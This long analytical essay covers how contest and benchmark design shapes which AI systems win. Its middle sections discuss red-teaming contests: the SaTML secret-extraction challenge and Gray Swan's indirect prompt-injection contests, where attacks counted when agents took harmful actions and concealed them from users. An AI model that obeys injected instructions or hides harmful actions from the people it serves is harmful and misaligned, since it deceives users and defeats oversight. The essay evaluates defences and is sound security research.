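Most contest scores are averages, so common cases count for more than rare ones. *Netflix Prize* (2009), a blog post that analyses the winning predictions, explains that a film whose ratings are hard to predict adds very little to the total error if few people have rated it. This is sensible for film recommendations, because a bad suggestion wastes an evening at most.

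A system must meet a safety property even in rare or hostile cases. Suppose two customer-service programs face 1,000 test requests, and in ten of these someone tries to get another customer's private data.

| | Ordinary requests handled correctly, of 990 | Attempts to get private data refused, of 10 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 970 | 10 | 98% |
| Entry B | 980 | 0 | 98% |

The scores are equal, but entry B gives away private data every time someone tries to get it. Failing every dangerous request lowers a program's average only by the share of the test those requests make up. Here that share is 1%, so a program could score 99% and still leak every time. A team with a week until the deadline would raise its score more by fixing 11 ordinary mistakes than by stopping all ten leaks.

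Organisers could instead rank entries by their score on whichever group of requests they handle worst. Entry B would then score 0%, and entry A about 98%, its score on ordinary requests, which it handles less well. This would remove the incentive to neglect rare cases, but the groups that matter most are often small, so luck would strongly affect the ranking. The organisers would also have to think of every dangerous group in advance.

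Even entry A's perfect record on the ten dangerous requests is weak evidence that it would rarely leak data in deployment. A program that leaks in a fraction q of such attempts will pass ten independent tests with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. For q = 0.26 this is about 5%, so ten refusals can't rule out a leak rate of about a quarter at the usual 95% confidence. After 1,000 refusals in a row, the upper limit on the leak rate would fall to about 0.3%, or 30 leaks in 10,000 attempts. These limits hold only if future attempts resemble the tested ones, and a data thief would look for attempts that don't.

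## Red-teaming contests: what surviving until the deadline shows

Data thieves look for attacks that a test left out, so red-teaming contests pay people to look for them first. Some contests rank attackers against fixed AI systems, and the winner finds the most ways to break them or finds them soonest. Others rank defences, and the one that the fewest attackers got past wins.

The deadline also works differently than on Kaggle, where more time lets teams improve their entries. In a red-teaming contest, the defences are finished before the attack begins, so more time can only help the attackers. A defence that holds until the deadline may be strong, or its attackers may have run out of time.

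### A contest between defences

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that ranked both attackers and defenders. The organisers ran it for SaTML, an academic conference on machine-learning security, and gave a chatbot a six-character secret that it must never disclose. Teams built defences around a language model, either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Each defence consisted of written instructions for the model and up to two optional filters that checked or changed its answers.

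Every defence had to pass a usefulness check before the attacks began, because a chatbot that refuses every request never leaks a secret but is useless. The organisers tested the defended chatbots on questions from two standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, using a somewhat different sample from the one teams could practise on. They also held test conversations, and could disqualify a defence that gave very short or unnatural answers. The thresholds were lenient, but the organisers accepted only 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

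Attackers could practise on each defence without limit, using random secrets. They then had ten guesses to find a fixed secret. A correct guess was worth up to 1,050 points, minus 50 for every scored chat, plus a bonus for the first teams to succeed. Each team that found a secret also reduced that defence's value by 15% for everyone, which gave attackers a reason to try defences that nobody had broken. The defence with the most value left at the end won. Ties went to the defence from which attackers had earned the fewest points, and then to the one that had gone unbroken longest. The organisers also had a rule for dividing the prizes if several defences survived.

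Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. Of 137,063 chats, 5,461 (4%) led to a correct guess. Only 35 of the 65 attacking teams found any secret, but on average about 14 teams broke each defence.

The best defence ranked first because the fewest teams extracted its secret, but some still did. The contest's own results therefore showed that it was unfit for any use where the secret must never get out, such as guarding a password.

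Contestants could still learn from the ranking. Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, although Team Hestia, one of the three prize-winning defence teams, found GPT-3.5 much better at following instructions. Two of those three teams also won prizes for attacking.

### Contests between attackers

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for AI developers, runs the largest public red-teaming contests. It awards prizes to attackers and publishes how often they broke each model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with 22 models that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The models acted as agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools, in 44 simulated workplaces. In one, an assistant with access to medical records had to keep each patient's records from other patients. New scenarios arrived in four weekly waves, and attackers didn't know which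 model they were facing. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of breaks, speed and first breaks.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every scenario. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives success rates from 1.5% to 6.7%, depending on the model.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest, which ran for three weeks with 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. The contest covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email, that an agent reads while working for a user. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attackers succeeded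 against all 13 models, but in only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Contest | Targets | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | 44 defences | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4.0% |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | 22 models | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Gray Swan, reported in 2026 | 13 models | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The three attack success rates are close, but the similarity means little because the contests differed in their rules, their models and what they counted as an attempt. In the 13-model contest, attackers could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts. Counting only submissions as attempts would make the success rate 12.8%, four times as high.

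The rate also depends on who is attacking. It averages over beginners and experts, so as a measure of safety it has the same weakness as other averages.

### What the deadline changes

In the 13-model contest, the number of breaks for each model rose nearly linearly with the number of attempts. The attackers had not run out of successful attacks when the contest ended, and twice as many attempts would probably have produced about twice as many breaks. The final count therefore depends on when the organisers stopped the contest.

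Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts to break it over the two main weeks, or about 860 a day, and about 60 succeeded. If the attempts came at an even pace and each had a 0.5% chance of success, there would have been about a 70% chance that nobody had broken the model had the contest closed after two hours. Had it closed after a full day, that chance would have been 1.4%.

Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, seems to have gone much the same way. In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, recalls that open models from Chinese developers often fell within minutes. He says models from OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies took many hours, but clever attackers could usually break them within about a day. These models would have survived a one-hour contest, but nearly every model would have been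 broken in a week-long one.

The success rate depends less on the deadline than the number of breaks does. When breaks arrive steadily, the rate is about the same whenever the contest ends, and Dziemian and colleagues found that the models' ranking was largely stable throughout. But for three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, breaks began to arrive faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because attackers had found something that worked and reused it. If the contest had stopped at 4,000 attempts per model, these three would have looked safer.

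In an extreme case, the deadline can decide which defence wins. Suppose attackers find defence A's only flaw after 5,000 attempts, and every later attempt succeeds. Defence B fails once in every 1,000 attempts, on average, from the start.

| Attempts before the deadline | Breaks of A | Breaks of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10 |

A wins the short contest but loses the long one to B. A company that installed A because it won the short contest would face attackers who have no deadline. This would be a rank change in the same sense as for the hospitals, although the system and the attackers' abilities are the same in both cases.

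A model's results can also depend on when it enters the contest. OpenAI's o3 entered the 22-model contest late, after attackers had spent weeks practising on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against o3.

Differences in effort also make it hard to compare contests. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the later contest's main waves, whereas in 2025 they had succeeded against every model in all 44 scenarios. Some of that difference is probably progress, but Opus 4.5 also faced fewer attempts. Assuming attempts were spread evenly, it faced about 320 per scenario, compared with about 1,900 for each model in 2025. The later attackers also had to hide what they had done.

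### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about a 39% chance of a break. The table shows how this chance grows for three rates, two of them the lowest and highest in the 13-model contest:

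| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

When an attack's success rate is small, cutting it to a tenth means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding at least once. This helps a great deal if each attempt costs money or risks exposure, but much less if a program can make the attempts automatically.

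If nobody succeeds in a contest, we can find the upper limit on the success rate as we did for the customer-service program's leaks, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. By this formula, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Willison was impressed by how much harder such attacks had become, but still advised against deploying a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Willison's reason was that someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through, a possibility that no number of failures by other people can rule out.

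When no attack succeeds, a smaller test leaves a higher upper limit on the true success rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. If we count each scenario as one independent attempt, the upper limit is about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

The 24 scenarios in which nobody broke Opus 4.5 are weak evidence for the same reason. Each had about 320 attempts, so the true attack success rate in any one of them could still be as high as about 0.9%, which is above the model's average over the whole contest.

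### Where independence fails

Real attempts are not independent, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures that show how far the formula can be off. They come from a Gray Swan benchmark of particularly strong attacks:

| Attempts | Reported chance of a break | Chance if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
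| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's chance of success for 100, probably because some targets are easier than others. If an attack always works in five of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 95, a single attempt at a random scenario has a 5% chance of success, and 100 attempts at that same scenario still have only a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. The real benchmark lies somewhere between this extreme and fully independent attempts.

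(The table also shows how little a success rate means without a description of the attacks. The same model gave way in 0.5% of attempts by the contest's mixed crowd, but in 4.7% of single attempts on this benchmark.)

The SaTML results have a similar pattern. There were 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, averaging about 116 chats each. If every chat had had the same 4% chance of breaking the defence, about 99% of the pairings would have ended in a break, but 51% did. Some defences were harder to break than others, some teams were better, and many teams gave up early while a few kept going.

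An attacker who can choose the target and will settle for any break can exploit this unevenness by going to the five scenarios where attacks always work. For a company that uses many agents, the chance of a break in its weakest scenario may matter more than the chance in a typical one.

Surviving many attacks is weaker evidence of security when many of those attacks are nearly the same. The SaTML chats contained only 40,878 different opening messages, and many of those began in the same way. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may contain one attack many times over. The organisers of the 13-model contest removed exact copies, but 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant remained. These worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

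The same applies to failures. If 1,000 failed attempts are variations on 20 ideas, and a variation almost always fails when the original does, the evidence is closer to 20 attempts than to 1,000. The upper limit on the success rate for a new idea is then about 14%, instead of 0.3%.

Attackers also learn, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have easily got past defences that stopped every attack in a fixed test set. Zou warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that such tests create a false sense of security.

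### Contest attackers and real ones

One objection is that the contests make attacks too easy. In the 13-model contest, attackers could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to get the agent to take. Real attackers would have to find this out themselves. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the separate filters that many products use as a second layer of protection, so the results apply to the models more than to the products.

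But "upper bound" holds only for attackers who have the same ability as the contestants and get one turn. A real attacker may be more skilled than the average contestant and may continue over several turns. The official rates are also lower because a break counted only if the agent hid it, although a company whose files are deleted has lost them whether or not the agent admits it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply about 2%, four times its official rate.

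Contests may also underrate a defence, because it can't change once the attack starts, whereas a company can repair a weakness after an attack. However, Debenedetti and colleagues note that attackers can keep trying until they get past a filter, while a defender can't update it constantly. Repairs also depend on somebody noticing the break, and a user would not have noticed most of the successful attacks in the 13-model contest.

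Mistakes in judging add further uncertainty. In that contest, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 against criteria such as concealment. The organisers set the passing score at 7 based on earlier contests and didn't adjust it to the new data. The 2025 contest also used automated judges, but participants could appeal to human experts at the UK's AI Security Institute. Attackers had no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly awarded them a break, so appeals probably corrected mostly wrongly denied breaks. When the organisers later chose attacks for a benchmark, they used a stricter automated judge.

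Even an attack correctly judged successful may have worked by luck. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, and many failed the second time against the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A single success proves that a model can fail, but not that the attacker can make it fail reliably.

### Comparing models

Every model in the two Gray Swan contests was broken, so that result doesn't help a company choose between them, but the rates at which attacks succeeded might. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyse the 13-model contest. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that the models differed sharply, and that such comparisons can inform users about the risks of each.

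The gap between Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) is certainly too large to be luck. If the attempts were independent, the margins of error would be about 0.13 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively. If repetition means that only a tenth of the attempts count as separate evidence, the margins grow to about 0.4 and 1.2 points, still far smaller than the gap. However, the difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) could then be due to chance.

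Uneven effort also doesn't seem to explain the large differences. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the attack success rate. Attackers saw only made-up names for the models, which matters because Anthropic, whose models had some of the lowest rates, had proposed the contest and advised on its design. The conditions were not quite equal, though, because most models ran without extended reasoning while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it. In the reruns, 30% of attacks succeeded against a version of Kimi K2 with reasoning, compared with 35% against a version without it.

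The reruns also tested whether the ranking would hold when every model faced the same attacks. Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished last in the contest by a wide margin, but in the reruns 45% of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with more than half against two other models. The contest was therefore a good guide to which model was most robust, but less reliable for identifying the least robust one.

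Attacks that had broken strong models generally worked on weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed set consisting mostly of attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look nearly perfect.

In 2025, the organisers also tried the attacks they had collected on two models that had not taken part, and the attacks worked on those too. This suggests that winning attacks from these contests carry over fairly well, at least to other models in the same simulated settings.

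### Current models

Newer models are harder to break. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July results from Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% within 15, so one attempt against it was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers.

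These benchmark results may overstate how well models resist new attacks. Gray Swan uses its contests to collect attacks for later tests, and after the 13-model contest it gave participating developers the successful attacks on their own models. Sharing them is a sensible way to fix weaknesses, but a later model could do well on similar attacks without being equally good against new ones, much as a Kaggle entry can overfit the public leaderboard.

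New contests are a better check, and Gray Swan now holds them regularly. The latest ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and tested 24 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That range is about as wide as in the 13-model contest, but the models and tasks had changed, so the similarity doesn't mean the best models have stopped improving.

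The attackers may be changing too. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking today's agents takes much more technical skill than fooling the chatbots of 2024, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's October contest offered $300,000, more than seven times the prize money of the 13-model contest. If strong attackers drop out despite the larger prize, success rates will fall even if the models stay the same. Organisers could check for this by including an older model in each new contest. If attacks on that model succeed less often than before on comparable tasks, the attackers have probably become weaker.

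## How rules and timetables change what wins

A contest can set separate time limits for contestants' work, for the evaluation of their entries and, in a red-teaming contest, for the attackers. Extra time for attackers can only expose more weaknesses in a finished defence. Extra time for contestants can improve their entries, and extra time for evaluation lets organisers use test cases that did not exist at the deadline. In the Konwinski Prize, a programming contest, teams had about three months to submit entries, and the organisers then spent another three collecting the test problems.

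### What a deadline costs contestants

A deadline may shut out good ideas that take longer to develop. Sculley and colleagues reply that whenever they combined the entries to a Kaggle contest, the result was hardly better than the top entry alone. If different teams had found different useful patterns, the combined entry should have been clearly better. They conclude that contests extract nearly all the signal in the data "within the competition's constraints".

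They give no figures. Another explanation is that top entries are often combinations already, so adding more models to them brings little. The entries also share the contest's timetable, data and scoring rule. If no team had time to collect scans from another hospital, combining their programs won't make up for that. A small gain in score also doesn't rule out a larger gain in deployment. When researchers combined three programs from the stroke contest, the typical result hardly changed, but the combination did better than the winner on the hardest scans.

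Short contests can still produce solutions that work beyond the contest data. In four weeks, teams in the OpenVaccine contest achieved a 25% improvement in predicting how fast mRNA vaccines degrade. The organisers then confirmed that the solutions worked on much longer RNA molecules than any in the contest. Nobody ran the same contest with a longer deadline, so we can't tell whether more time would have produced better solutions.

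Organisers can also reward progress before the deadline. ARC Prize (2026), the latest round of the abstract-puzzle contest, added two prizes for the best open-source entries partway through. The first, worth $37,500, covered work up to June 30. Rivals can then build on the leaders' code before the contest ends, though this probably leads to more near-identical entries, like the copied ensembles in the knee contest.

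### The case for competitions as a gold standard

Sculley and colleagues make a broader argument about evaluating generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. It has four steps:

1. A generative model should face tasks unlike any it has met before, because otherwise it may be repeating answers it has seen.
2. Once a test is online, nobody can be sure that it is new to a model, so a fixed, published test can't stay trustworthy.
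3. Contests supply a steady stream of new tasks, and all entries face each task at the same time.
4. Contest platforms have rules against deliberate cheating that also prevent accidental leaks.

They conclude that researchers should treat these rules as the gold standard for rigour, even if outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly.

The first step suits a model that people will use for many kinds of new problems. It suits a fracture detector less well, because a hospital wants test scans that resemble its own patients' scans, whether or not they resemble the training data.

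The evidence for the second step is strong. SWE-bench tests whether AI agents can fix real problems that users reported in public software projects on GitHub. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed tasks that models had probably seen in training and recalculated the ten best results. Success rates fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had screened, and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a related test. These are relative drops, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as 10%. On SWE-bench Verified, the drops were larger for hard tasks than for easy ones. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI says it dropped the test because scores increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

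New tasks have their own problems, though. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes the repair of a successor test with 731 public tasks. 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the suspected faults, and 642 tasks remained in the test. Organisers who write new tasks for every contest have to do this kind of checking each time or accept that some tasks are faulty.

The third step is only partly right. If all entries face a task at once, no team can learn from an earlier team's attempt, but the answer may already be in a published paper, as happened in the protein function contest described below. The fourth step depends on how well organisers apply the rules, and Kaggle's own competitions have had many leaks.

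Even if all four steps hold, they show only that a contest score accurately reflects performance on the chosen measure, which could still be the wrong one. Sculley and colleagues answer that organisers have strong incentives to choose good measures, which makes scores more likely to reflect real-world performance. Their example is OpenVaccine, but one success can't show that contests reflect real-world performance better than other tests do. They also call for studies of how well competitions "connect to real-world performance", so they evidently regard the question as open.

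They also have an interest in the answer, because they wrote the paper at Kaggle, whose owner, Google, also develops generative models. They disclose this, and it doesn't make their argument wrong, but the studies they ask for would be more convincing if someone else did them. Their paper makes a good case for comparing generative models on fresh, hidden tests rather than old, published ones, but it offers very little evidence that the winners work in deployment.

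### Nine rules and the evidence for them

Several design choices could make winners more reliable. In the table, "comparison" means someone has compared results with and without the rule, or on the kind of data the rule would add. "Partial" means a comparison in which other things changed too, and "reasons" means the case for the rule rests on argument.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Basis |
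|---|---|---|---|
| Run entries as code on an isolated server | Leakage | Limits on computing | Partial |
| Use labels that do not exist yet | Leakage | Delay, incomplete labels | Reasons |
| Write new tasks | Contamination | Experts' time | Reasons |
| Collect test data after the deadline | Contamination | Delay, uneven difficulty | Partial |
| Hide the test sites | Shortcuts, distribution shift | Finding hospitals that will take part | Comparison |
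| Validate before making claims | Undetected score drops | Delay, a second dataset | Comparison |
| Declare ties within the margin of error | Luck | Often no single winner | Reasons |
| Check minimum requirements before ranking | Winners unfit for use | Possibly no winner | Reasons |
| Repeat the contest | Luck, outdated results | Permanent upkeep | Reasons |

### Isolated servers

If the organisers run every entry on a server without internet access, contestants can't label the test cases by hand or fit their programs to them, as the winners of the earthquake contest did. The closest thing to a comparison is AIRA2, the system of AI agents discussed earlier, which did much better when a separate process computed its scores from hidden labels, but the researchers fixed the data splits at the same time.

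Even an isolated server leaks a little information with every score it reports, so Cioppa and colleagues recommend keeping a strict limit on submissions. They also suggest hiding the leaderboard until the end, because strong early scores may discourage newcomers.

ARC Prize (2025) changed its rules in a similar direction, after its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set. The live leaderboard now used a "semi-private" set, and the organisers reported scores on the private set only once, at the end. Three teams appear in both the final results and an undated ARC Prize table of high scores, which presumably came from the live leaderboard. Their scores fell from 16.9% in the table to 16.5% in the final results, from 15.4% to 12.6%, and from 11.9% to 6.5%. The teams stayed in the same order, but the third team's score fell by almost half. Luck or harder puzzles could explain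 some of the drop.

Under this rule, the best entry may be much weaker than the best system available. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams took part and the top entry solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. A company willing to spend more per puzzle, or to use a model that runs only on its developer's servers, would learn little from that ranking.

### Labels that do not exist yet

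The Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA) is a contest to predict what proteins do. Its fifth round, CAFA 5, ran on Kaggle in 2023 with more than 1,600 teams. The organisers released the sequences of about 140,000 proteins, and teams predicted each protein's functions, choosing from a standard vocabulary of more than 40,000 terms. After the deadline, the organisers waited for biologists to establish some of the missing functions by experiment, then scored the predictions against them. The database didn't have these labels during the contest, so nobody could leak them.

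Chervov, Vakhrushev and colleagues (2024) report in *ProtBoost* that their runner-up entry's score dropped after the deadline, from 0.62 in the preliminary scoring to 0.582 in the final result, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The two scores used different labels, so the drop doesn't show how much leakage the design prevented.

The missing labels were also not entirely secret. *GORetriever*, the winning team's paper on the part of its entry that searches scientific literature, reports that about 92% of the proteins already had literature linked to them. Adding that part to an older program raised the program's score on the final test from 0.587 to 0.604. Chervov and colleagues suspect that text helped because papers often report a function before the database lists it.

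The literature search is legitimate by the time-based test for leaks that Rosset and colleagues proposed, since a program in use could read the same papers. But it changes what the contest measures. A program that finds published discoveries would help the curators who maintain the database, but not a biologist studying a protein that nobody has written about. The search probably didn't decide first place, because the older program scored 0.587 without it, slightly above the runner-up.

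CAFA also shows how ending an evaluation too early can penalise correct predictions. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers usually collect new labels for only four to six months. If a program correctly predicts ten functions and biologists confirm four of them in that time, the other six can count as errors. A program that is good at predicting functions that take years to confirm could therefore lose to a worse one.

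### Newly written tasks

An international team of mathematicians wrote new problems at the level of national competitions for the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of Kaggle contests. Contestants' models had probably been trained on most of the older problems and their solutions, which are online. *AIMO Remarks* (Frieder, 2025) describes the Olympiad as one of Kaggle's largest contests and finds that open models are rapidly catching up with proprietary ones on tasks where researchers agree on a benchmark. This doesn't tell us whether the new problems changed who won. The organisers could find out by running the same entries on old problems and comparing the rankings.

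Checking the answers may take more work than writing the tasks. In First Proof, mathematicians posted ten research problems and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems solved at least six, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to check. In some cases it was also unclear how much people had helped. The organisers ran the second round under tighter controls, and one of its main findings was again how hard the solutions were to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The most successful system used $3,186 of computing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved several problems for $117, so a ranking by correct answers alone would hide a large difference in cost.

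### Data collected after the deadline

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, launched the Konwinski Prize in December 2024. It offers $1 million for an open-source AI that solves more than 90% of the tasks in a new version of SWE-bench (Konwinski, 2024, *konwinski prize*). The contest was meant to measure how well AI programmers do "when they can't cheat". By the March deadline, 616 teams had entered (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). The organisers froze the entries and tested them on issues that users reported after the deadline.

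The winner solved 7.5% of the tasks and received $50,000. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* misleadingly presents this as the score of "top AI models", but the prize was for open-source entries and aimed at small, independent teams. Semafor's *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* reports that the best SWE-bench score at the time of the launch was 55%, but that was for the best system of any kind. The gap between 55% and 7.5% therefore reflects the size of the models as well as any contamination.

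*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) has a fairer comparison. The best agent solved 19.25% of a set of recent issues, compared with 43.20% in a run on the older benchmark. Unfamiliar software doesn't explain much of the gap, because agents solved only 23% of the recent issues even in projects that the older benchmark also uses. But people had screened the older tasks, which may have made them clearer or easier, so it isn't certain how much of the drop was due to contamination.

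These results are a poor guide to today's agents, which have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified. But they do show that organisers who collect their test after the deadline can't control how hard it will be, so a fixed target such as 90% may be harder to reach in some rounds than in others.

### Hidden hospitals and a second test

Cioppa and colleagues use the term "golden samples" for test cases that an independent party holds and never publishes. In medicine, these could be scans from hospitals that contestants can't identify. Shortcuts such as recognising a training hospital's scanner would not improve an entry's score on those scans.

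In the sepsis contest, an entry's rank by utility at two familiar hospital systems did not predict its rank at a third, unfamiliar one, so giving the third more weight would probably have changed the order. In the mammography contest, the order was almost the same in Sweden as in the United States, and a hidden Swedish site would have changed very little. Organisers can't know in advance whether an unfamiliar site will change the order.

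When organisers keep test cases secret, outsiders can't check the scores, and developers don't know what their programs will face. Cioppa and colleagues suggest keeping cases private at first, then giving them to contestants without labels, and finally publishing them for training. Organisers would then need a steady supply of new private cases.

A validation phase tests the leading entries again, on new data, before anyone makes claims about them. It doesn't change who wins. The organisers of PANDA, the prostate biopsy contest, ran one and found the false alarms on American biopsies that the contest's own data had not shown. In the Toronto test of the neck-fracture winners, sensitivity fell by 20 points. Testing on data from the hidden hospitals that decide the ranking can't replace this phase, because the winner's score there is partly luck.

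### Ties, minimum requirements and repeats

Organisers can declare ties by comparing each entry with the top scorer on the same test cases and giving joint first place to all those whose deficit could easily be due to chance. They should not compare neighbours on the leaderboard, because every neighbouring pair could be tied even when the first entry is clearly better than the last. A small test could leave dozens of teams sharing a prize, but a second criterion that hospitals care about, such as speed, could then separate them. It is unclear whether teams would work as hard for a shared first place.

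Some ranking rules make results unstable even without noise. Suppose A beats B on one task, B beats A on another, and the organisers add up their places, with the lowest total winning. A and B tie on three. If a third entry, C, comes between them on the first task and last on the second, A still has three but B has four, so A wins because C entered. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest on dental scans, who ranked teams in roughly this way. The organisers later found several accounts, apparently linked to one group, with identical scores on many test cases, and removed the duplicates before computing the final ranking.

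Minimum requirements prevent an entry from winning with a high score if it does badly on something essential. The usefulness check in the SaTML contest was one such requirement. Organisers could do the same for safety, for example by rejecting any fracture detector that misses too many unstable fractures. Entries close to the limit will pass or fail partly by luck, so the test has to include enough of the cases that the requirement measures.

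ARC Prize and the Konwinski Prize require a minimum score only for the main prize. In 2025 the best ARC entry scored 24% and earned $25,000, while the grand prize, which required 85%, went unclaimed. Readers could see from the results that the best entry was still far from the target.

Repeating a contest helps separate skill from luck. The team that won CAFA 5 had also come first in the two previous rounds, which would be unlikely if its lead were mostly chance. Repeats can also measure progress. De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) report in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* that entries to the fifth round were more accurate than all methods from earlier rounds. But a new round usually has new test cases, and if they are easier, scores rise without progress. Organisers can correct for this by running old entries on the new cases.

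Phan and colleagues built LAFA to evaluate programs continuously. Developers submit programs in sealed packages that can't download new data, and LAFA scores them at each release of the protein database, about every eight weeks instead of every three years. It started with three programs, four simple baselines and 7,401 proteins. Users can compare results from a four-month window with those from an eight-month one, which would show whether CAFA's short evaluation favours the wrong programs. They can also compare a program with a retrained version of itself to see how much relying on old data has lowered its score.

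### A fracture contest, redesigned

Suppose organisers plan an ordinary three-month contest on finding neck fractures. They would pool scans from several hospitals, with fractures in about half the scans, split them at random and give the prize to the entry with the lowest log loss. They now want a winner that hospitals could use to move urgent scans up the queue.

They first need to know how many fractures the test requires. If an entry's true sensitivity is p and the test has n independent scans with a fracture, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Setting this to 0.05 gives

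n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05².

| Expected sensitivity | Fracture scans needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 139 |
| 80% | 246 |
| 70% | 323 |
| 50% | 385 |

The neck-fracture winners averaged 67% sensitivity on Toronto's scans without contrast, so 70% is a sensible assumption, and the organisers need 323 scans with a fracture. If 4.2% of scans show one, as in Toronto, they would have to go through about 7,700 scans. Experts don't need to reread them all, because a random sample of about 630 scans without a fracture is enough to measure a specificity of around 93% to within two points. The organisers can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the positive predictive value for any hospital's prevalence.

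The contest could run as follows:

1. Before it opens, the hospitals state their requirements. A program must find at least 80% of fractures and flag at most 10% of scans without one.
2. The organisers set aside three hospitals that contestants never learn about. If each is as busy as St Michael's in Toronto, two years of archived scans will contain about 330 fractures.
3. For three months, teams submit code to an isolated server. The public leaderboard uses only the training hospitals and, as in the Ladder, shows only clear improvements.
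4. At the deadline, the organisers freeze each team's program, including its cut-off for flagging a scan, and run it once on the hidden hospitals' scans.
5. They reject programs that miss the requirements and rank the rest by sensitivity, with ties.
6. Six other hospitals then collect new scans for a year, which should bring in another 330 fractures. The organisers test the leading programs on these before they say anything about patients.
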